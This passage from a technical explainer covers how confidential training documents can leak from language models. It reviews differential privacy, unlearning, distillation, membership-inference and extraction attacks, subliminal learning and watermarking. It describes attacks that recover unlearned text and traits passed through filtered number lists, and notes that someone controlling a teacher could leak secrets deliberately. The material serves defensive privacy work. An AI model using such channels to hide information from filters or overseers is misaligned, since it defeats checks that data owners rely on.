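The same holds with D and D′ swapped, so the two probabilities are equal. If two collections agree on everything Ben may read but differ in 20 hidden documents, we can turn one into the other by changing one document at a time, and no change affects any probability. The model therefore has the same distribution for both collections, as noninterference requires. Conversely, if hidden documents can't affect what Ben sees, changing any one of them makes no difference, so the definition holds for those documents with ε = δ = 0.

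For positive ε, *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) accordingly describes differential privacy as "ε-noninterference" with respect to each row of a database.

Wutschitz and colleagues' statement of the equivalence assumes that all users may read the data they contribute. Differential privacy usually groups data by contributor, whereas labels group it by reader, and the two groupings can conflict. If Ben scans a sealed letter that only Carol may read, grouping by contributor makes the letter Ben's data, but its label bars Ben from reading it.

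Wutschitz and colleagues also note that ε can be zero only if training ignores the sensitive data. A model that learns anything from the memo has a positive ε, so letting Ben use it is always a declassification.

### Facts that appear in several documents

Companies usually want to protect facts, and a fact can appear in many documents. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a survey about a genetic disease, to which Ada and her son Byron each contribute one record. If Ada's genes were different, Byron's might be too, so both records could change. The effect on the survey's result could then be twice what the guarantee allows for one record.

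In general, a method that is (ε, δ)-private for one record has the following guarantee for k records together, as *Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (2022) states:

(kε, δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1))

Suppose the company trains with ε = 0.5 per document, and ten documents name Birch as the company to be bought. The guarantee for the name is then only ε = 5, so the probability ratio can reach e⁵ ≈ 148 instead of 1.6. The highest probability Ben could assign to the true name rises from 19% to 95%. The allowance δ also grows by a factor of about 227. These are worst-case limits, and the actual leak may be much smaller, but the company can't count on that when it chooses a label.

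To keep ε at 0.5 for the name, the company could train with ε = 0.05 per document, which requires much more noise. It could also treat the ten documents as one unit and clip their combined gradient. Airavat let data owners define such groups, for example to protect a whole document when each record was one line. Either way, someone has to know which documents contain the name. Wutschitz and colleagues note that when people work together, their data may contain large groups of related records that the company doesn't know about.

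Protecting a whole security domain this way is even harder. Tiwari and colleagues used Reddit domains with between 3,000 and 900,000 examples each. At ε = 8 per example, the formula gives ε = 24,000 for the smallest domain, which is no protection. Tiwari and colleagues consider differential privacy a better fit for services with millions of users, where each user's data is its own domain and separate experts would take too many resources.

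### What recent systems protect

The same ε can mean very different things, because systems choose different units of protection:

| Work | Unit of protection |
|---|---|
| Google's VaultGemma | A sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Ramesh and colleagues' fine-tuning tests | A sequence of 512 tokens |
| Sha and colleagues | One training record |
| *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* | One prompt |
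| The definition used by Wutschitz and colleagues | All the data of one user |

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) studies how private training affects factual accuracy. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) cites 2024 work on user-level protection for fine-tuning, so privacy guarantees can cover larger units. But even a user-level guarantee weakens if Ann and Carol both write emails about Birch.

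### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. Google Research's announcement called it the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence.

Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The batches had to be this large to keep the noise from overwhelming the gradients, as a rough calculation shows. In units of C, the noise on each weight was 0.614, which across a billion weights adds up to a vector of length 0.614 × √10⁹ ≈ 19,400. The clipped gradients of 518,000 sequences can add up to a length of at most 518,000. With a batch of 1,000 company documents, they could reach at most 1,000, and the noise would be 19 times as long. An adapter with a million weights would reduce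 the length of the noise to about 614, which is one reason to combine private training with adapters.

The guarantee came at a considerable cost in quality. The table compares VaultGemma with a model of similar size that Google trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2 from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
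| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers conclude that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

They also ran the standard extraction test on about a million training samples. They found no exact or near-exact copies, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorized some text.

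But the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units, and Google's training data could include the same document up to seven times. For a short document that fills one sequence each time, seven copies give ε = 14 and a probability ratio of up to 1.2 million. In 2026, Diwan, Wang and Alabi therefore tested text likely to be repeated, using 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text (*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*). VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on similar data without differential privacy.

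Diwan and colleagues didn't have VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't check how often it contained each passage. They also didn't compare the results with unseen text, so the model may have predicted some of the completions without having memorized them. But in one case, the model correctly produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, which is strong evidence of memorization because a hash looks random. Their result doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is much weaker for repeated text.

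### Private fine-tuning in 2026

Most companies would apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a public model. *JUMP* (2026) tested this with an adapter for a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked words. The last column shows the success of a membership inference attack, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| ε | Perplexity (lower is better) | Attack score |
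|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 4.66 | 0.675 |
| 20 | 7.05 | 0.520 |
| 10 | 7.89 | 0.514 |
| 1 | 18.67 | 0.502 |

Even ε = 20 nearly stopped this attack, although the guarantee at that level would permit an almost perfect one. A company that wants strong proven protection has to accept a perplexity at least as high as the one in the last row. If it settles for ε = 20, it is relying mainly on this test, and someone may later find a better attack.

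In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used a stronger attack, in which the attacker trains a similar model for comparison. Against private fine-tuning with ε = 8, the attack scored an average of 0.73 for data unlike the original model's training data and 0.78 for similar data. The averages were 0.51 and 0.55 when the attacker could compare only with the original public model.

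At ε = 0.1, the stronger attack still had average scores of 0.61 and 0.64, but such a strict guarantee should keep the score below about 0.55. Either the attack detected some other difference between the two sets of texts, or the training didn't provide the stated guarantee. Either problem could also have raised the scores at ε = 8.

ε also doesn't determine how much a model reveals in practice. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) fine-tuned the same model on the same data with different training settings, all giving the same ε and δ, and the resulting models revealed very different amounts. Settings that made a model more useful often made it reveal more. An owner should therefore test the particular model before releasing it, as well as checking the guarantee. If the company uses confidential files to choose the settings, that choice must also be counted against the privacy budget.

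Researchers are slowly reducing the loss of quality. Sha and colleagues train only the layers that tolerate noise best. At ε = 5, this raised a small model's average accuracy on four language tasks from 65.0% to 67.3%. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) used a more compact adapter, which lowered perplexity on one dataset from 53.8 to 48.7 at the same ε. Training all the weights did slightly better, so training fewer weights doesn't always help.

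Private training can reduce a model's factual accuracy without raising its perplexity. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and checked the claims in the articles it then wrote. On AI topics from after the model's original training, 37.7% of claims were correct with ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with private fine-tuning at ε = 16, and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%. Yet the privately trained models often had lower perplexity than the ordinarily fine-tuned one.

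In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. With ordinary training, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With private training at ε of 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. A name repeated in ten memos may therefore be much safer than the formula for groups suggests. But private training would also keep the model from learning the holiday allowance in the handbook, because it treats public and secret facts alike. Private fine-tuning is better suited to teaching a style or a common task than to teaching a company's facts.

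### Withdrawing a document

Permissions can also become stricter after training. Suppose the merger falls through and the company promises to stop using the memo. The memo's reader set is now empty, so by the join rule nobody may use a model trained on it. The company has to remove the memo's influence from the model before anyone may use it again.

Deletion is exact if the resulting weights have the same distribution as weights trained from scratch without the memo. They don't have to match any particular run, because training is partly random. Retraining from scratch meets this standard but takes the computation of a full training run.

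Deleting a separate expert, as Shi and colleagues do, removes everything it learned from its domain. To remove a single document from a larger set, a company can use SISA, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The company divides its documents into separate groups, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models answer together, for example by voting or averaging their predictions.
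2. It divides each shard into slices. Training starts with the first slice, continues on the first two together, then on the first three, and so on. The company saves a checkpoint before adding each slice.
3. To delete a document, the company loads the last checkpoint from before the document's slice and repeats the training from there without the document. The other shards stay as they are.

Suppose 1,000 documents are split into ten shards, and each shard into five slices of 20. If every stage goes through its documents once, training a shard takes 20 + 40 + 60 + 80 + 100 = 300 document readings, or 3,000 for all ten shards. If the memo is in the fourth slice of its shard, deleting it means repeating the last two stages without it, which takes 79 + 99 = 178 readings, about 6% of the total.

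Sharding saves less retraining when many people withdraw documents at once. Ten documents chosen at random would affect between six and seven of the ten shards on average. With more shards, each deletion would require less retraining, but each model would learn from less data. Like separate experts for security domains, the models also can't learn patterns that only appear across shards.

A differentially private model provides a weaker form of deletion with no extra work. The probability of any training outcome is within a factor of e^ε, plus δ, of what it would have been without any one document. If 100 documents are withdrawn, however, ε is multiplied by 100, so ε = 0.5 becomes ε = 50. Retraining the model privately also uses the remaining documents a second time, so someone who has seen both versions can learn more about those documents than either version allows alone.

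### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning tries to change the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the document. A simple method reverses training, moving the weights so that the error on the memo rises. To protect the model's other abilities, many methods also keep the error low on documents it should retain:

minimize −L(memo) + α × L(retained documents)

Here L is the training loss, and α sets how much the retained documents count. This takes far less computation than retraining, but a high error on the memo doesn't show that its information has been removed from the weights.

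Compressing a model after unlearning can restore the information it was meant to lose. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%. The researchers explain that these methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding them often gives the same values as rounding the original weights.

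This can happen in the model with two weights. After training with p = 4 and m = 6, its weights are 4 and 2, and it answers the memo's question with 4 + 2 = 6. Suppose unlearning changes the second weight to 2.3, so the answer becomes 6.3. Rounding both weights to whole numbers restores the answer 6.

Further training can have the same effect. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) gave an attacker some of the facts that a model was supposed to have lost. Fine-tuning the model on those facts recovered 88% of its pre-unlearning accuracy on other facts that couldn't be guessed from them. If the company had used unlearning to remove 100 project memos, someone with copies of a few might be able to recover facts from the rest.

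Further training can restore unlearned text even if the new training data doesn't come from the deleted material. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took a model that had undergone unlearning and trained it on general information about the Harry Potter books. It again produced memorized passages that unlearning was supposed to have removed.

Deeb and Roger also found signs that information learned in fine-tuning is easier to remove than information from a model's original training. The memo might therefore be easier to remove than a famous novel, and newer methods may do better than the ones tested. But as with extraction tests, failing to recover the memo is only weak evidence that it is gone. Private fine-tuning on other data doesn't reliably delete text either. In tests by Marek and colleagues, most adapted models kept nearly all the passages that the original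 model had memorized.

### Labels after a withdrawal

The label depends on which method the company uses. This table assumes that it trained on the handbook, the payroll file and the memo, and then withdrew the memo from everyone:

| What the company does | Who may use the model |
|---|---|
| Keeps an ordinary model unchanged | Nobody |
| Retrains from the start without the memo | Ann, Ben |
| Retrains the memo's shard from an earlier checkpoint | Ann, Ben |
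| Deletes a separate memo expert | Ann, Ben |
| Uses approximate unlearning | Nobody, unless the company declassifies the model |
| Keeps a private model already released to all staff | Ann, Ben, Carol, if the release terms still allow it |

Exact deletion gives Ben access to a model he couldn't use before, because the payroll file and the handbook are now its only sources. This holds only if the memo has no other route into the model. If a comment in the payroll file mentions Birch, the retrained model will learn that name again. The company also has to redo any decisions it based on the memo, such as when to stop training or which news articles to include.

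With approximate unlearning, the company may accept the remaining risk, but it has no proven limit like ε to base that decision on. It should at least test the compressed and further-trained versions of the model it plans to use, since the memo may reappear in those.

The company also has to find and delete old checkpoints, backups and compressed copies. It can't delete a copy that someone has downloaded, and retraining the original doesn't change other models that were trained on its answers.

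## Distillation and synthetic data

Suppose a company wants a smaller, cheaper version of a model for everyday use. It starts from the model that only Ann may use, which was fine-tuned on the handbook, the payroll file and the merger memo. This model, the teacher, answers 100,000 questions about public topics, and the company trains a small student model on the answers. The student never receives a confidential document, but its training data comes from a model that did, so it may not be safe to give to all three employees.

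The join rule doesn't allow this. Training computes the student's weights from its starting weights, the questions and the teacher's answers, so its label is

ℓ(student) = ℓ(starting weights) ⊔ ℓ(questions) ⊔ ℓ(teacher)

The student is labeled {Ann} even if its starting weights and the questions are public. If the company later withdraws the memo, nobody may use the student until the company distills it again from a teacher that never trained on the memo.

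### How information gets from teacher to student

The most obvious route is copied text. If the teacher's answer to a question includes a memorized sentence from the memo, that sentence becomes part of the student's training data. A filter can at least search for such sentences.

Probabilities are harder to filter than tokens. In many forms of distillation, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, rather than just the token it picks. A list of 100,000 probabilities, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to 1.6 million bits, while one token from a vocabulary of that size carries at most 16.6 bits.

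Confidential information can also pass through text that looks harmless. Training a teacher model on a confidential memo may make it slightly more likely to choose certain ordinary words or numbers, and a student model trained on enough of the teacher's output can learn the same tendency.

In the model with two weights, a student can learn both secrets from answers that resemble neither. With p = 4 and m = 6, the teacher's weights are 4 and 2. Suppose the company asks the teacher about the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3), which appear in neither document. The answers are 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 and 4 + 3 × 2 = 10. Only one pair of weights gives both answers, so a student that fits them perfectly also has the weights 4 and 2, and it answers the memo's question with 6.

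### Membership inference through the student

A language model has far too many weights for anyone to solve for them this way, so researchers have measured how much gets through. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, tested whether distillation hides which examples a teacher trained on. They trained teachers on one part of a dataset and students on the teachers' probabilities for another part. The datasets contained images, Wikipedia text, shopping records and hospital records. To find out whether a teacher had trained on a particular example, their attack works as follows:

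1. The attacker trains 100 teachers on similar data, half of them with the example and half without it, and distills a student from each.
2. The attacker measures how strongly each student favors the correct answer for the example. One bell curve summarizes the scores of the students whose teachers had the example, and another summarizes the rest.
3. The attacker calculates the score s of the real student and the ratio p_in(s) / p_out(s) of the heights of the two curves at that score. A high ratio means that the teacher probably trained on the example.

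On average, the attack was less accurate on students than on teachers, but for many examples it was nearly as accurate. For 5% of the images, distillation lowered the attack's accuracy by less than 8 percentage points. These cases matter more than the average because a label has to protect every document.

In one case, attackers could tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on a picture of a red parrot, from predictions for ten other photographs alone. Only two of the ten showed birds. The others had similar red colors, and training on the parrot had made the teacher more likely to classify them as birds. Answers about Birch's competitors might likewise reveal that a teacher had trained on a merger memo.

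A student can't reveal more about the documents than its teacher does, because it learned about them only through the teacher. Jagielski and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the teacher, for example with differential privacy. They also found that distillation gives little protection to the student's own training data, so if the company queries the teacher with confidential emails, the emails' confidentiality labels matter as much as the teacher's.

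Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, repeated the test with larger language models. They split 11,000 instructions and answers in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled students on the other using six methods. The best attack on each teacher scored between 0.93 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing. Attacks on students scored up to 0.83, depending on the distillation method. Smaller students leaked less but were also less useful.

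These teachers were unusually easy to attack, so the results may be worse than they would be for a model trained on billions of documents. A model that a company has fine-tuned on a few thousand files is probably closer to these teachers.

### How much memorized text survives

Membership inference needs only a faint trace. To see whether whole passages survive, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, compared three models fine-tuned on the same million web passages: a large teacher, a small student that learned from the teacher's probabilities, and a model of about the student's size with ordinary training. The table gives the percentage of passages that each reproduced in the standard 50-token extraction test, for three model families:

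| Model | Pythia | OLMo-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary small model | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Teacher | 0.33 | 8.90 | 3.45 |

Nearly all the passages that the Pythia student memorized were easy ones that the teacher and the ordinary small model had also memorized. The student reproduced 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized but the small model had not. Another student, trained on text written by the teacher, reproduced 50 of them.

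Both figures are low, but the two students were trained differently from the one in the company's plan. The student that learned from probabilities was trained on the passages themselves. The other was trained on the teacher's continuations of the first 50 tokens of every passage. The extraction test uses the same prompts, so this student's training data included every passage the teacher had memorized. The experiment therefore shows how much a student retains of text it has seen. If the company asks only public questions, the teacher should write out much less of the memo for the student to learn from.

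Borkar and colleagues could also use the teacher's perplexity and how well a passage compresses to predict which passages the student would memorize. When they removed all 706 memorized passages and distilled again, the new student memorized only four others. A company could screen its data this way, though payroll files contain a lot of repetitive text, which compresses well.

Translation models gave a different result. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) compared students trained on a teacher's translations with ordinary models of the same size. The students reproduced 3.4% more of the original human translations, although only about 18% of those translations had reached them through the teacher. An extreme form of memorization, in which a model writes the complete translation after seeing at most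 three quarters of the source sentence, accounted for a 57% larger share of the translations the students reproduced.

In both studies, students memorized less than their teachers, but the studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't settle whether distillation generally reduces memorization compared with ordinary training. To label the student, the company needs to know how it differs from a student whose teacher never saw the memo. Comparing it with an ordinary model trained on the memo doesn't help, because Ben isn't allowed to use that model either. The join rule is probably too strict for most individual documents, since most leave nothing extractable in the student, but the student's label has to cover the exceptions too.

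### Facts that the student never saw

Probabilities can also reveal memorized facts that are missing from the student's training data. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 6,000 strings of random numbers, each assigned at random to one of 1,000 categories. There was no pattern to learn, so the teacher could only memorize the assignments. They then trained students of the same design on the teacher's probabilities for some of the strings and tested them on the rest:

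| Share of the strings used for distillation | Correct answers on the other strings |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Suppose the company's teacher model has memorized every employee's pay grade, and Ann leaves the directors out of the distillation data to protect them. The student model might still get many of the directors' grades right, because the teacher's probabilities for everyone else come from the same weights that store the directors' grades.

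In a simpler model with 1,600 weights, students recovered the teacher completely once they had about as many exact outputs as there were weights. When the teacher had memorized 2,016 examples, a student that saw 80% of them got at least 99% of the rest right.

Three conditions favored the leak: the data was artificial, the student had the same design as the teacher, and the researchers flattened the probabilities, which gives the small ones more weight. When they barely flattened the probabilities in another experiment, the students learned nothing specific to the teacher. Removing the smallest probabilities also reduced the leak. A company can therefore lower this risk by training the student only on the teacher's chosen answers, although copied text then becomes the main concern.

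### Subliminal learning

Text without any visible connection to a secret can still change a student. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced their procedure:

1. A model receives an instruction to love cats, for example, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
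2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. A fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. The researchers ask this student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

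δ ≈ η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. To see whether the two models moved in similar directions, we multiply the changes:

δ · Δ ≈ η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. If Δ came from a single training step, the student's step also improves its performance on the teacher's training task or leaves it unchanged. This is an approximation for small steps, and it gives the direction of the change but not its size.

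Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend the argument to longer training and test it on handwritten digits. The teacher learned to recognize digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs, which were unrelated to digits, on images of random noise. The student then recognized digits much better than chance, but only if it started from the same weights as the teacher.

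Control experiments make it unlikely that the numbers contain a hidden message that any model could read. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers in each answer eliminates the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) exchanged number lists between two model families, Qwen and OLMo. After training on lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, an OLMo student named cats 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% before training.

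Later studies disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues used a LoRA adapter of the right size to raise the share of answers that named wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share was only 12.9% without the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect is usually absent when all the weights are trained, and that adapters and other limits on training strengthen it.

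In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find subliminal learning after training all the weights of a small model with 160 million parameters. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights, which the theorem doesn't cover. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. In these small models, much of the effect survived when the researchers kept only how often each number appeared, which fits poorly with the shuffling result in larger models.

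A company that distills one adapter into another on the same base model meets the conditions under which the effect is strongest.

### What subliminal learning means for filters and secrets

A trait passed from teacher to student even through a filter that allowed only three-digit numbers, which is stricter than any filter a company would use on its assistant's answers. Checking each answer for confidential content therefore can't show that a student is independent of the memo. Examining the whole dataset may reveal more. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions a method that recovers a teacher's hidden trait from its output by searching for the instruction that would best explain that output.

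The evidence that students pick up specific facts, such as a salary, is more mixed than the evidence for general tendencies, such as a love of cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on an arbitrary formula that turns four numbers into four others. They then trained students on the teacher's responses to unrelated prompts, with all digits removed. When a student was trained on the teacher's probabilities, its answers explained 38% of the variation in the formula's results, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear rule. When a student was trained only on the teacher's text, its answers explained none of the variation, although it did learn to answer with four whole numbers.

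In another of their experiments, the teacher had learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for number lists replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and to none containing a man's name. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), researchers adjusted a teacher's internal state to favor a particular phrase, which led its students to give that phrase a higher probability. Someone who controls the teacher might therefore be able to leak a short secret deliberately.

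None of these experiments tested whether a fact from an ordinary training document, such as one employee's salary, reaches a student through filtered text. The results are a good reason to keep the teacher's label on the student, but they don't show that such facts usually reach the student.

### Private voting by many teachers

The company can lower the student's label safely if it limits how much any document can affect the teacher's answers. The best-known method, according to Jagielski and colleagues, is PATE, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016. It uses many teachers:

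1. The company divides its documents into 100 separate parts and trains one teacher on each.
2. The teachers vote on the answer to each public question.
3. The company adds random noise to each vote count and keeps only the answer with the highest noisy count.
4. The student trains on the questions and the winning answers.

Suppose the teachers vote 51 to 49 for yes on a yes-or-no question. Without noise, the answer is yes. If the memo had been different, its teacher might have voted no and tied the vote, so one document could decide the answer.

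Suppose the noise on each count follows a Laplace distribution with an average size of 4. Yes wins with probability 62% when the vote is 51 to 49 and 50% when it is tied, so the probability of no rises from 38% to 50%, a factor of about 1.3. In general, changing one teacher moves one vote, which changes two counts by 1 each. The guarantee for each question is therefore ε = 2/4 = 0.5, which allows the probability of an answer to change by a factor of up to 1.65.

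If only one teacher was trained on a secret, it is outvoted 99 to 1, so the student is very unlikely to learn the secret. The guarantee weakens if documents that name Birch go to several teachers, but the company can avoid this by giving all the documents about the merger to the same teacher, so that together they affect only one vote, however many there are. This makes PATE better suited to protecting a whole project than a method that counts each document separately.

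The privacy loss still grows with the number of questions. Adding up the losses from 100 questions gives ε = 50, but more careful accounting gives a much lower total when nearly all the teachers agree. Voting works best for questions with only a few possible answers. To write free text, the teachers would have to vote on every token.

### Synthetic records

Some companies use a model to generate invented records to share in place of real ones. For example, Ann might fine-tune a model on the payroll file, have it generate 10,000 imaginary employees, and give the list to an outside developer. Even if none of the names is real, the list still has the label {Ann, Ben} because it is derived from the payroll file.

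*The Canary's Echo* (2025) tested whether someone who sees only synthetic text can tell which real records were used to train the model that generated it. The researchers planted special records, called canaries, in the training data, varied how often each appeared, and ran membership inference attacks on the generated text. They conclude that synthetic text can leak a significant amount of information about the real records.

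They also found that the usual canaries are a poor test of synthetic data. Researchers who audit a model directly often plant very unusual text, because models memorize it in a way that is easy to detect. But a model rarely writes anything like that text when it generates ordinary records, so the records show little trace of it. If Ann plants only random codes in the payroll file and finds no sign of them in the list, she may wrongly conclude that the ordinary employees are safe too. Even a well-designed test gives only a lower bound on how much leaks.

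### Finding out afterwards

A company may also want to know whether someone has already trained a student model on its model's answers. One way to find out is to watermark the answers by changing how the model chooses words, so that someone with a secret key can detect a statistical pattern. In a common scheme, the key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves, and the model slightly favors one half, called green.

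*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a weak form of the watermark. The company can test for this by counting green tokens in the suspected student's output. If the model never trained on the text, about 5,000 of every 10,000 tokens would be green, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,250 or more, at least five standard deviations above that average, would happen by chance about three times in ten million. Repeated phrases should count only once, since they would otherwise make the evidence look stronger than it is.

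*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that a test for whether a student model was trained on watermarked text gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the training text had the watermark. At that threshold, the test would wrongly flag about one in 100,000 models that had not been trained on watermarked text. Without a watermark, detection is difficult in most realistic cases.

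A negative watermark test is weaker evidence than a positive one. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that student models can learn to generate watermarked text themselves but lose the ability after fine-tuning on normal text, so someone could try such fine-tuning to hide a student's origin. The same paper warns that people can imitate another model's watermark to damage its owner's reputation, so a positive test doesn't always prove where a text came from.

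A watermark can also serve as a rough label. If the company uses a different key for each access policy, a positive test shows which policy applied to the student's teacher. The test doesn't show whether the student contains any information from the memo, and the watermark can't stop anyone from using the student.

In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) trace particular documents by adding plausible passages about something that doesn't exist. The company could put several descriptions of an imaginary supplier in the merger folder. If a model can later give the location of the supplier's headquarters, it probably learned this from the folder, directly or through a teacher model. The company can ask through an ordinary chat window, without access to the model's probabilities. It should ask some unrelated models the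 same question first, in case the answer is easy to guess.
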